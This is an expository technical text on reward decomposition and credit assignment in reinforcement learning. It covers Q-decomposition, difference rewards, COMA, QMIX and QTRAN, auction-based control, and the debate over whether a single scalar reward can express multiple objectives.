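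### Three assumptions about the next action

Each sub-agent must assume how the agent will act next, and Laroche and colleagues compare three such assumptions. An egocentric sub-agent assumes that the agent will take the action that the sub-agent values most, as in Q-learning. An agnostic sub-agent assumes that the agent will act at random, and an empathic one assumes that the agent will follow the arbitrator.

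In the two-goal example, moving to a goal scores 1 under all three assumptions, but the value of waiting changes:

| Planning | Assumed next action | Value of waiting | Proof of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Best for this sub-agent | 1.80 | Yes |
| Agnostic | Random | 0.86 | Yes |
| Empathic | The arbitrator's choice | 0.90 | Only if every sub-agent observes the full state |

Egocentric planning lets each sub-agent learn its values without knowing anything about the others. Each sub-agent's estimates converge as long as its own part of the state is enough to predict how that part will change next, but the sum of these estimates is not a value the agent can achieve.

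Agnostic planning keeps this independence and avoids attractors, because all the sub-agents evaluate the same random policy. Their values therefore add up to the exact value of taking the next step and then behaving randomly. An agent that plans this way looks ahead poorly. It also keeps well away from hazards it could easily walk past, since a random walk beside a hazard would often end in it.

Empathic planning is the only one of the three whose total satisfies the optimality equation for the whole task. But the arbitrator's choice depends on every sub-agent's objective, so a sub-agent that observes only the agent's position and one fruit can't predict a detour around a ghost. The agent's behaviour looks erratic given those observations, and the sub-agent's value estimates may never converge. To restore the optimality guarantee, the designer has to give each sub-agent the full state, which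 the decomposition was meant to avoid.

### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested the three options on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions. Each position except the starting one has a one-half chance of holding a fruit, and two ghosts move at random. The player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for each contact with a ghost. The game ends after 300 steps or when the fruit has run out. The best possible average score is 37.5, and random play averages about $-80$.

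The full game has about $10^{28}$ states. A sub-agent for one fruit position needs only 76 states, and a sub-agent for one ghost needs 5,776, both few enough to store in a table. The baselines were linear Q-learning, which did worst, and two versions of DQN, a standard method that learns Q-values with a deep network. The DQN agents stopped improving at a score of around 20, and the decomposed agents did considerably better.

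Among these, egocentric planning with a discount factor of 0.4 did best, and empathic planning with 0.9 came close behind. Egocentric planning with 0.9 did very badly, as the theory predicts for a four-action maze. At 0.4, short-sightedness did little harm because going to the nearest fruit is a decent strategy in this game. Egocentric planning also helped near the ghosts, because its ghost sub-agents compute values as if the agent will dodge. With empathic and especially agnostic planning, the agent leaves a wider margin and collects less fruit.

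The low discount factor made the agent sensitive to noise. A reward five steps away is worth about 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.4, compared with 0.59 at 0.9, so a little noise can hide it. When the team added random noise to every sub-agent's reward, empathic planning did better than egocentric planning even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

The team also combined egocentric ghost sub-agents with empathic fruit sub-agents, which performed very well even with a high discount factor. Ghosts only repel the agent, so their sub-agents don't create the kind of attractor that several fruits do. A designer can choose the assumption separately for each term, which seems more useful than looking for a single best one.

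### Ms. Pac-Man and the Hybrid Reward Architecture

The best-known result for this family of methods came the same year from an overlapping team at Microsoft Maluuba. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) built a network with a separate output, or head, for each term of the reward. In its basic form, each head learns egocentrically, as if it alone will choose all later actions. The team acknowledged that the sum of the heads' values is then generally wrong for the whole task, but accepted this because each head is much easier to learn.

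The first experiment compared the architecture, known as HRA, with DQN on a grid where the agent collects five fruits. HRA did clearly better than DQN with an identical network. It did best when its heads evaluated the random policy, while the usual target worked best for DQN.

On Ms. Pac-Man, HRA's scores were far above those of earlier programs and of the human players used as a benchmark:

| | Fixed start | Random start |
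|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |

The heads in this version also used the random policy, so the result supports agnostic planning, not egocentric planning. This version also relied heavily on knowledge supplied by its designers. The program extracted the position of every object from the screen, learned nearly 1,800 small value functions for reaching particular places, and multiplied them by weights that the designers had set for pellets, fruit and ghosts. A3C, a standard learner that doesn't split the reward, scored only 2,423 and 589 even when it received the objects' positions. The positions alone were therefore not enough, but A3C didn't get the other help, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting the reward. The fruit task tests that effect more cleanly, but it is much easier.

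Adding up the heads' values also caused a problem. An early version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse with further training. When only a few pellets remained, their total value was small, but the ghосts' penalties had not shrunk, so the agent kept avoiding ghosts and failed to finish the level. This became worse as the agent learned to predict ghosts better. The team solved the problem by rescaling the total of the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost weight from $-1{,}000$ to $-10$, but the rescaled total no longer estimates the return from any fixed reward.

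Simpkins and Isbell created a similar imbalance on purpose. They multiplied the wolf-avoiding sub-agent's reward by ten, as might happen if two programmers had written the sub-agents separately, and the additive system settled at a lower score. The fault lies in the reward scale rather than the learning rule, since an arbitrator that adds correctly will still pursue the wrong objective if one term is ten times too large. In their alternative, Arbi-Q, the arbitrator uses a separate reward for the whole task to learn which sub-agent to put in charge at each step. It ignores the size of the Q-values, so rescaling did no harm, and it worked equally well with Sarsa and Q-learning sub-agents. But it can only pick the action with the highest Q-value for some sub-agent, so it would never find the middle corridor. A designer also has to write the extra reward, and some objectives can't sensibly be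 put on a common scale.

In most later work that adds up Q-values, the sub-agents evaluate the combined policy. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA's target with that of a 2020 method by Lin and colleagues, which differs only in using the next action with the highest total Q-value. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses the same correction for a robot that learns a separate map of Q-values for each reward term. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also updates its sub-agents with the arbitrator's policy, to avoid what Russell and Zimdars called the "illusion of control".

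### Finding out which reward term drives behaviour

Splitting the value function can help a designer see what has gone wrong, even when it doesn't improve the agent. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) adapts soft actor-critic, a widely used method for continuous actions, to learn one Q-value for each reward term. A single policy still maximises the weighted total.

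Learning many values is harder than learning one, and a simple version did clearly worse than the original soft actor-critic across eight simulated tasks. Soft actor-critic avoids overestimating values by training two networks and using the lower estimate. Doing this separately for each term made the total too low, which partly explains the worse performance. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the terms from whichever network gave the lower total. With this change and a technique for handling conflicts between the terms' learning signals, average performance slightly exceeded the original's.

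They then defined the influence of a reward term as the amount by which the policy's next adjustment would change without it. Let $Q_{\neg i}$ be the total without term $i$, and $w_i$ the term's weight. Up to a constant factor, the influence at the chosen action is

$$\lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i} \rVert = |w_i|\,\lVert \nabla_a Q_i \rVert,$$

where $\nabla_a$ measures how quickly a value changes with the action. A term can therefore be large and still have no influence. If a robot can expect 50 points for staying upright whichever way it moves its leg, those points don't affect the choice of movement.

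One of their examples is a two-legged robot that has to cross rough ground. It gets a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had far more influence than the reward, and the robot learned to stand still. The team lowered the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it back to its original value of 1 during training, so the final objective was unchanged. The robot made significantly more progress early on and learned faster.

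In another example, a lunar lander had to wait many steps after touching down before the simulator gave it the landing reward. The actual return rose as the reward drew nearer, but the predicted value of landing stayed flat because the agent's observations didn't change during the wait and so didn't show how much time was left. Adding a timer to the observations made the predictions much better. A single value function would have mixed this error with the values of the other terms.

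The separate values estimate what the current policy will earn, so a designer can't use them to predict how the agent will behave after retraining with different weights. *Strategy Masking* (2025) changes an agent's behaviour by reweighting the Q-values of separate reward terms. A weight of 0 removes a term, and a negative weight punishes what the term used to reward. The method accounts for the change in policy by assuming, in its learning update, that the next action will also follow the new weights. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) estimates when the agent will collect each kind of reward, as well as how much.

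### Separate values in recent robots and language models

Robotics researchers now often train one policy with several critics, which are networks that estimate values. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) uses four critics because a single critic had great difficulty learning the task. The four cover getting up, movement style, movement regularity, and staying upright afterwards. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) uses three critics, for the task, exploration, and action regularity, and trains the policy on a weighted sum of their advantages. These critics all evaluate the policy that controls the robot, so they avoid the error that creates attractors.

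It is harder to say how much the separate critics help. In *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026), a humanoid robot trained with two critics succeeded in 65.2% of its reaches, compared with 53.8% for one trained with a single critic. But each was trained only once, and the two also differed in the update rule, the reward weights and the sequence of training tasks.

Some designs put the advantages on a common scale before adding them. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) does this for a robot's walking, arm movements and foot contacts. *GDPO* (2026), from NVIDIA, applies the idea to language models. It modifies GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's total reward with the group's average, so two answers with the same total get the same advantage even if one earned it for accuracy and the other for style. GDPO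 normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. It did better than GRPO in all of NVIDIA's tests.

However, the sum no longer ranks answers by their total reward. Suppose a model writes four answers, each earning 1 point for being correct and 1 for following the required format. Two answers are only correct, one only follows the format, and one does neither. The first three have the same total. After separate normalisation, each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.42 and the well-formatted one about 0.73, because following the format was rarer in this group. Raising the reward for correctness to 1.1 would give the correct answers a higher total but still a lower advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that equal totals needn't lead to equal advantages, and counts this as a benefit because the learner keeps information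 about trade-offs. That may well help training, but if the designer meant the total to be the shared objective, the learner is now optimising a slightly different one.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly and that conflicting rewards still interfere when they update the same policy. It proposes using separate policies for the different rewards and mixing the policies instead.

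## Paying each part for the difference it made

Suppose two robots each choose between two sites, one worth 10 and the other worth 4. Robots at the same site share its value equally. If each robot's reward is what it collects, both go to the first site and get 5 each. Neither gains by leaving, because the second site is worth only 4. Together they collect 10, although they would collect 14 if they split up. The scheme fails the same-direction test, since a robot that leaves the second site to join the other at the first raises its own reward from 4 to 5 but lowers the total from 14 to 10.

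A difference reward gives each robot the team's total minus what the total would have been without that robot. When both are at the first site, removing either one leaves the total at 10, so each gets 0. If one moves to the second site, the total is 14 with it and 10 without it, so it gets 4 and therefore moves. Q-decomposition needs the total to be a sum of known terms, whereas a difference reward needs only the total and some way to work out what it would have been without each robot.

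### Subtracting what the part can't change

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), call this reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after Frank Capra's film about a man who gets to see the world without him. Let $z$ be the joint behaviour of all the parts and $z_{-i}$ the behaviour of every part except $i$. The reward for part $i$ is

$$D_i(z) = J(z) - J(z_{-i}, c_i),$$

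where $c_i$ is a fixed default that replaces whatever part $i$ did. For the two robots, the default was to be absent.

If only part $i$ changes its behaviour, from $z$ to $z'$, the subtracted term stays the same, so

$$D_i(z) - D_i(z') = J(z) - J(z').$$

When a part changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the shared objective, which is more than the same-direction test requires. This equality holds for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on the part's own action. The default can even be an action the part could never take, as long as $J$ is defined for it.

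Wolpert and Tumer want a reward to be both factored and learnable. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, define learnability as the reward's sensitivity to the part's own actions divided by its sensitivity to the other parts' actions. The whole team reward is factored, but its learnability falls as the team grows. Suppose a robot in a team of 100 could add 4 to the total by changing sites, while the amount each of the other 99 collects varies independently with a standard deviation of 3. The total then has a standard deviation of about 30, and the robot would need roughly 450 tries of each site before the gain of 4 reached twice its standard error. If no other robot goes near those two sites, the difference reward cancels the others' contributions and one try of each site is enough. Wolpert and Tumer compare the team reward to stock options,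 which motivate employees better in a small company, where they can see how their work affects the share price.

In general, a factored reward cannot depend only on the part's own actions. Wolpert and Tumer show that, under fairly mild approximations, the most learnable difference reward subtracts the average of $J$ over the part's own possible actions. They call it the Aristocrat Utility. This reward is circular, because the average depends on how often the part takes each action, and that changes once the part starts learning from the new reward. A fixed default close to the part's average action avoids this and keeps most of the benefit.

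The guarantee covers only one part changing at a time. If both robots leave the first site at the same time, they meet at the second and the total drops to 4. The two robots carrying a table through the worse door also remain stuck, because either one loses by switching alone under a difference reward, just as it does under the team reward. Tumer and Agogino write in their abstract that these rewards align the agents' equilibrium with the best outcome for the whole system. That is true of the small example they analyse, but the table-carrying example shows that it isn't true in general.

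### Tests with up to a thousand agents

In Tumer and Agogino's example, two rovers have two steps to collect rock samples worth 10 and 5. The first rover can reach the sample worth 10 on the first step, and the second rover can reach it on the second. If the first rover takes it, a reward for samples collected gives that rover 10 points. Its difference reward is 10 on the first step and $-10$ on the second, when the other rover would otherwise have collected the sample, so the sum is 0. If the first rover collects the sample worth 5 instead, it earns 5, and the team's total rises to 15.

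They then simulated 40 rovers on a 20-by-20 grid and 100 on a 32-by-32 grid, with the most valuable samples in one corner. Rovers rewarded for what they each collected did worse than rovers moving at random, because they all headed for that corner. The team reward did slightly better but learned slowly, and it got worse as the number of rovers increased. Difference rewards did very well, and the version with an average action as the default came close to the best possible result with 40 rovers. Rewarding rovers for what they each collected did less badly on a map where plenty of useful samples lay around the valuable ones, so the benefit of a difference reward depends on how much the parts interfere with each other.

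The choice of default matters more than one would expect from the proof. Wolpert and Tumer tested three defaults on a problem where players choose which nights of the week to visit a bar, and a night is worth little if it is too empty or too crowded. Averaging over the possible choices worked well throughout. "Attend every night" worked badly when players went out on only a few nights, but did as well as averaging when they went out on six of the seven, where the two defaults are close. All three rewards are factored, so the differences in performance come from learnability.

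Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003), found a larger gap. Each agent decides whether to include one faulty sensor in a group, and the aim is for the errors to cancel. With 1,000 sensors, the Aristocrat Utility beat a simple search by a factor of about twenty. It was also the only reward they tried that let the agents make good use of extra sensors. Because the problem has a single step and a formula for the total, it is easy to compute what the total would have been if an agent had chosen differently, which is not true of most hierarchies.

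### A learned critic in place of a second simulation

To compute a difference reward exactly, the designer has to rerun the task once for each part with that part's action replaced. This is expensive in a simulator and impossible in the real world. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replace the reruns with a learned estimate. Their method, COMA, trains one critic to estimate the Q-value $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$ of the joint action $\mathbf{u}$ of all the agents. The advantage for agent $i$ is

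$$A_i(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi_i(u')\,Q(s,(\mathbf{u}_{-i},u')).$$

The sum is the average value over all actions agent $i$ could have taken, weighted by its policy $\pi_i$, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

Suppose one robot is at the first site and the other currently chooses that site 75% of the time. The critic's values are 10 if they share the site and 14 if they split up, so the second robot's average is 11. Choosing the first site therefore has an advantage of $-1$, and choosing a different site has an advantage of $+3$. Because this average is the baseline, the designer doesn't have to choose a default action.

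This is the Aristocrat Utility again, but COMA avoids its circularity by using the result only to weight policy updates. The subtracted average, $b$, doesn't depend on the action the agent has just taken, so its expected effect on the update is zero:

$$\sum_u \pi_i(u)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(u)\; b = b\,\nabla \sum_u \pi_i(u) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal joint policy under the usual assumptions for methods that train a policy with a critic, including that the critic has a suitable form and that the policy changes much more slowly than the critic learns.

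A critic with one output for every joint action quickly becomes too large as agents are added. With five agents that have ten actions each, it would need 100,000 outputs. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated, so it needs only ten.

The tests used small battles in StarCraft, where each unit could observe only its own surroundings. These are the average percentages of battles won:

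| | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons, 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |
| Shared critic, ordinary advantage | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| Separate critics (better of two versions) | 56 | 63 | 57 | 27 |
| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |

The method in the second row uses the same kind of critic as COMA but subtracts one average for the whole team, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the counterfactual. COMA scored 4 to 10 points higher, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap on every map except the one with wraiths. Moving from separate critics to a shared one made a bigger difference on most maps. On the map with mixed units, a simple rule to run into range and attack one enemy at a time beat every learned method on average.

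A learned critic can also be wrong about actions the agents rarely try, and it often has to compare those actions. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) add in *QMIX* that a critic over joint actions becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents. Foerster and colleagues had found that exploration was the tighter limit.

### Shapley values

Difference rewards don't add up to the team's reward. When both robots are at the first site, the team earns 10 and the difference rewards add up to 0. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition, does add up. It imagines the parts joining one at a time, records how much each one adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order:

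$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[J(S \cup \{i\}) - J(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, and $J(S)$ is what the team would achieve with only the parts in $S$.

At the first site, whichever robot joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. A robot that moves to the second site has a value of 4. Equal sharing gives the same values, so a robot that maximises its Shapley value stays where it is. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit after the event, but as a reward it can fail the same-direction test, because its average includes orders in which the robot joins first. In those orders, the robot gets credit for value that the other would have collected anyway.

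Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the team's result for every subset of parts, which is about a million subsets for 20 parts and a billion for 30. Difference rewards for all 20 parts require only 21 results. Practical methods therefore estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which parts can join the team, which adds noise to the reward.

### Learning to split a team value

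Another approach skips the counterfactual and learns a separate score for each agent's actions, fitted so that the scores together predict the team's return. The agents train together but can act alone afterwards, each choosing its own highest-scoring action. This works if the separate choices add up to the best joint choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this condition Individual-Global-Max:

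$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{u}) = \big(\arg\max_{u_1} Q_1(u_1),\, \dots,\, \arg\max_{u_n} Q_n(u_n)\big)$$

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), from 2017, satisfy it by making the team value a plain sum of the agents' scores. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) includes the one-line proof. If $\bar u_i$ is agent $i$'s highest-scoring action, then for any joint action

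$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{u}) = \sum_i Q_i(u_i) \le \sum_i Q_i(\bar u_i) = Q_{\text{tot}}(\bar{\mathbf{u}}).$$

In Q-decomposition, the sub-agents all score the same action, so an arbitrator has to combine their scores. Here each agent controls its own part of the joint action, so they can act without an arbitrator.

QMIX allows more than a sum. It combines the scores with a neural network whose weights can't be negative, so that

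$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

An action that raises an agent's own score can then never lower the estimated team value. This is the same-direction test applied to estimates, so if the estimates are poor, the action may still lower the true return. A second network sets the weights from the full state of the game, so an agent's score can count for more in some situations than in others.

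Rashid and colleagues show the difference between VDN and QMIX with a two-step game. One agent first picks which of two games the pair will play. The safe game always gives a reward of 7. In the risky one, each agent chooses A or B, and the pair gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN adds the agents' separate scores, so its values for AA and BB must add up to the same total as its values for AB and BA. The true totals are 8 and 2, so VDN cannot represent all four values correctly. It learned a value of 6.51 for BB, so its agents chose the safe game and got 7. QMIX learned the correct value, and its agents got 8.

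QMIX did at least as well as VDN on all six StarCraft maps, and its lead was largest where the team had different types of units. On two of those maps, VDN did worse than a hand-written rule. The two methods performed equally well with eight identical marines, where concentrating fire on one enemy is enough. Agents that each learned on their own, using the team reward, never won consistently.

QMIX can't exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same time, as in the two-site problem. If both robots explore at random, VDN's best-fitting sum gives 13.5 for sharing the first site (the true value is 10) and 10.5 for splitting up (the true value is 14), so VDN sends both robots to the first site. QMIX can combine the robots' values nonlinearly, but it can't rank the first site above the second for a robot when the other robot is away and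 below it when the other robot is there.

Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, learns the true team value separately, without restrictions. It adds a correction, which doesn't depend on the actions, to the sum of scores, and requires the result to match the true value only at the agents' preferred joint action. For every other joint action, the corrected sum only has to be at least as high as the true value. Since the sum is highest at the preferred action, no other joint action can have a higher true value. QTRAN found the best joint action in a one-step game where VDN and QMIX both failed, and its advantage grew as the penalty for poor coordination increased.

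Even QTRAN needs a task where separate preferences can identify the best plan. With the two sites, the plan is equally good whichever robot takes the first one, and no pair of separate preferences picks out exactly those two plans. A small asymmetry, such as one robot collecting slightly more at the first site, would make one plan best and let separate preferences identify it.

### Bidding for control

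The parts can also set each other's rewards by trading. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), each part can do one thing, such as take a particular action or run a trained skill. At every step the parts bid for control. The highest bidder acts, pays the second-highest bid, and receives the environment's reward plus whatever the highest bidder at the next step offers. The profit of winner $i$ is

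$$r_t + \gamma \max_k b_k(s_{t+1}) - \max_{j \ne i} b_j(s_t),$$

where $b_k(s)$ is part $k$'s bid in state $s$.

In a single auction of this kind, which economists call a Vickrey auction, a bidder can do no better than bid what control is worth to it, because its bid decides whether it wins but not how much it pays. If two parts value control at 8 and 6 and bid truthfully, the first wins, pays the second bid of 6, and makes a profit of 2. That profit equals its difference reward, because without it the other part would have acted and produced 6. Tumer and Agogino had noted the resemblance between their rewards and this branch of economics.

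Chang and colleagues prove that if every part values control at its optimal Q-value for the whole task, truthful bidding makes the best part win in every state. In practice nobody knows those values at the start, so the next bidder's offer is used instead, much as ordinary Q-learning uses a value function's estimate of the next state. This weakens the result, because the value of control then depends on others' later bids. Truthful bidding is still an equilibrium, and it produces the best policy for the whole task.

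Other equilibria can give control to a part that values it less. Suppose control is worth 1 to one part and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0. The first part wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to take over, so neither gains by changing its bid. Inflated bids also give earlier parts too much reward, because those parts receive the full highest bid even though the winner pays only the second-highest. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

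The remedy is to give every part a clone with the same ability. If both copies bid truthfully, the two highest bids are equal, so the winner pays what the previous winner receives. The winner's profit is then zero, which is again the difference reward, since removing one of two identical copies doesn't reduce the team's reward. Cloning doesn't remove every bad equilibrium, because one copy could still bid 100 while all the other parts bid 0. When the copies share a bidding policy, as they did in the image task below, their bids can't diverge like this.

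The experiments are small. In a choice between four options worth 0.2 to 0.8, cloned bidders came closest to bidding the true values. In a corridor of six states with a reward only at the far end, systems without clones failed to find the best policy. The system that learned fastest had clones and gave each winner exactly what the next winner paid. Clones alone did not prevent a bubble, because the bids were partly random and the two highest could still differ. When each winner received the highest of the next bids but paid only the second-highest, the part that moved left outbid the part that moved right, with or without clones, even though the goal was on the right.

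In a third task, which is closer to ordinary hierarchy, the parts were trained skills for opening a door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue goal. Chang and colleagues first trained the system with a reward for reaching green, then switched the reward to blue. The auction adapted much faster than a standard upper-level policy that chose among the same skills, and fewer of its network weights changed. They call this suggestive evidence that local payments leave unrelated parts unchanged. In the image task, each part rotated or shifted a picture of a digit so that a fixed classifier could read it, and the system reached an average return of 0.933 out of 1.

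### Changing one field of a plan

Rerunning the task with one thing changed is practical again when language models work in teams. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a plan for a team of other models. For each worker, the plan specifies a duty, one of three model sizes, and which earlier workers' outputs the worker receives. The plan earns a reward for a correct answer, with a bonus for using few tokens and a penalty for a complicated structure.

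The basic training method is GRPO, which gives every token of a plan the same advantage. COLLATOR adds a comparison for a single field. It takes a plan $y$ and makes a copy $\tilde y$ with one change: it removes a link between two workers, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or swaps a worker's model for the next smaller size. It runs both plans and computes

$$\Delta R = R(y) - R(\tilde y).$$

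If the original did better, training makes its wording of that field more likely relative to the edited wording, and it does the opposite if the copy did better. The rest of the plan receives no direct signal from the comparison. Larger differences count for more, up to a cap, and the method ignores differences below 0.01.

The edited version serves as the default $c_i$. The program also stores workers' outputs and reruns only those whose input has changed, which saves computation and keeps unrelated random variation out of the comparison.

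Chen and colleagues tested the weight of this extra signal on questions in general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and algebra (AQuA). The table gives accuracy, with the average number of worker tokens per question, adjusted for model size, in brackets.

| Weight of the comparison | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO alone) | 83.08% (2,543) | 93.40% (3,743) | 85.43% (3,013) |
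| 0.05 | 84.32% (2,148) | 94.32% (3,362) | 86.22% (2,056) |
| 0.10 | 78.38% (2,643) | 87.33% (3,421) | 77.56% (2,491) |

At a weight of 0.05, accuracy rose by about one percentage point on each set. That is 19 more correct answers out of 1,531 on MMLU, 12 out of 1,319 on GSM8K and only 2 out of 254 on AQuA. The savings of 10% to 32% in worker tokens are more convincing, and they make sense because two of the three edits test whether the plan works without something that uses tokens. Across six benchmarks, COLLATOR averaged 90.72%, compared with 88.53% for the best alternative, a fixed tree of workers. But most of the improvement over the untrained planner came from imitating example plans and from GRPO.

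The comparisons increased the number of tokens used in training by 21.6%, from 7.33 million to 8.90 million, but running a finished plan took no extra computation. The method is sensitive to its settings, though. Doubling the weight to 0.10 lowered accuracy to 5 to 8 points below GRPO alone, even though the comparisons still measured the effect of each edit in the same way.

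## When sub-objectives conflict: weighted sums, trade-offs and priorities

All the schemes for assigning rewards assume that the parts serve one shared objective, $J$. But the designer of a delivery robot may want punctual deliveries, few collisions and low energy use, and improving one can worsen another. The same-optimum and same-direction tests compare a part's reward with $J$, so the designer can't apply them without a way to rank policies that do well on different aims. Researchers disagree about whether a single number can always provide that ranking.

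### The case for a single reward and the reply

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward, a single number at each step. They say this number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. They regard learning with several separate objectives as a special case, and argue that solutions to special cases don't usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

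One of their examples is Go. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and had great difficulty combining the results. AlphaZero received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all these abilities in a form that already fitted together. This is a serious argument against giving each part of a system its own reward. But winning is the only aim in Go, so the example doesn't show that a single reward can balance conflicting aims.

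Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation. They reject the claim that single rewards are the general case, because a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry. A method that handles lists therefore also handles single rewards, but the reverse isn't true. They also argue that an agent that has only observed its total reward can't adapt quickly when priorities change, because it never learned how its actions affected each aim. They expect designers to find it easier to write several rewards than one that captures everything they care about.

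Their last objection is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues think this agent resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent consumes all available resources to make paperclips. A separate reward for safety would help only if the designer thought to include it and gave it enough influence. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that several objectives don't guarantee control over a superhuman system.

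To some extent the two papers answer different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities could emerge from maximising some reward, while much of the reply is about whether a reward can express what a particular designer wants. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give an exact answer to the second question. They start from a designer's preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. A reward with a matching expected sum exists if and only if those preferences meet five conditions:

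- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences don't run in a circle.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it is still better after the designer mixes the same chance of C into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

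The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Some ordinary-looking aims violate them. Suppose the designer wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the robot averages at most one collision per shift. Plan A delivers 6 parcels per shift with one collision, and plan B delivers 10 with two, so the designer has to choose A. Now suppose that, under either plan, the robot spends half its shifts on a quiet route, where it delivers 4 parcels with no collisions. Plan A then averages 5 parcels and half a collision, while plan B averages 7 parcels and one collision. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers B.

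Adding the same quiet route in both cases reversed the preference, which breaks independence, so no single reward can express this aim. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form and show that a limit on an average can also break continuity.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a designer's aims should meet these conditions. Someone who thinks the conditions define rational preference can say that the collision limit is a badly stated goal, and that the designer should penalize collisions in the reward instead. Anyone who accepts limits and strict priorities as legitimate aims has to give up at least one condition. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Miura that lists of rewards can express strictly more than single rewards, but add that the extra preferences always violate one of the five conditions.

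### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

The usual way to turn several objectives into one number, called scalarisation, is a weighted sum. If $J_k(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ on objective $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight on that objective, the learner maximises

$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_k w_k\,J_k(\pi).$$

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The scores of all such policies make up the Pareto front. There is no reason to choose a policy that isn't Pareto-optimal, since some other policy improves on it without doing worse on any objective. Choosing between Pareto-optimal policies requires a judgement about which objectives matter more.

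Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for punctuality and safety. All three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of $w$ on punctuality and $1-w$ on safety, their weighted sums are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two sums is always at least 5, so no weights select the third policy, even though a designer might well find only that one acceptable. If it scored (6, 6), equal weights would select it.

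Vamplew and colleagues describe the general rule that no linear weighting favours a policy in a part of the front that curves inwards. The policy scoring (4, 4) is in such a part because it falls below the straight line between the other two.

A designer who cares only about long-run averages loses nothing by using weights, because tossing a coin each morning to choose between the first two policies gives an average of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both aims. But each day the robot would be either completely unpunctual or completely unsafe, so a designer who needs every day to be acceptable would still want the third policy.

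### Many policies, non-linear utilities and strict priorities

One alternative is to learn a set of policies that covers the front and choose among them later. Vamplew and colleagues recommend a cycle in which the system learns the best policies for all possible preferences, selects one, runs it, and lets an overseer review the outcome. If the overseer's priorities have changed, the system can switch to another policy without retraining. It can also report which trade-off it made and what the alternatives were.

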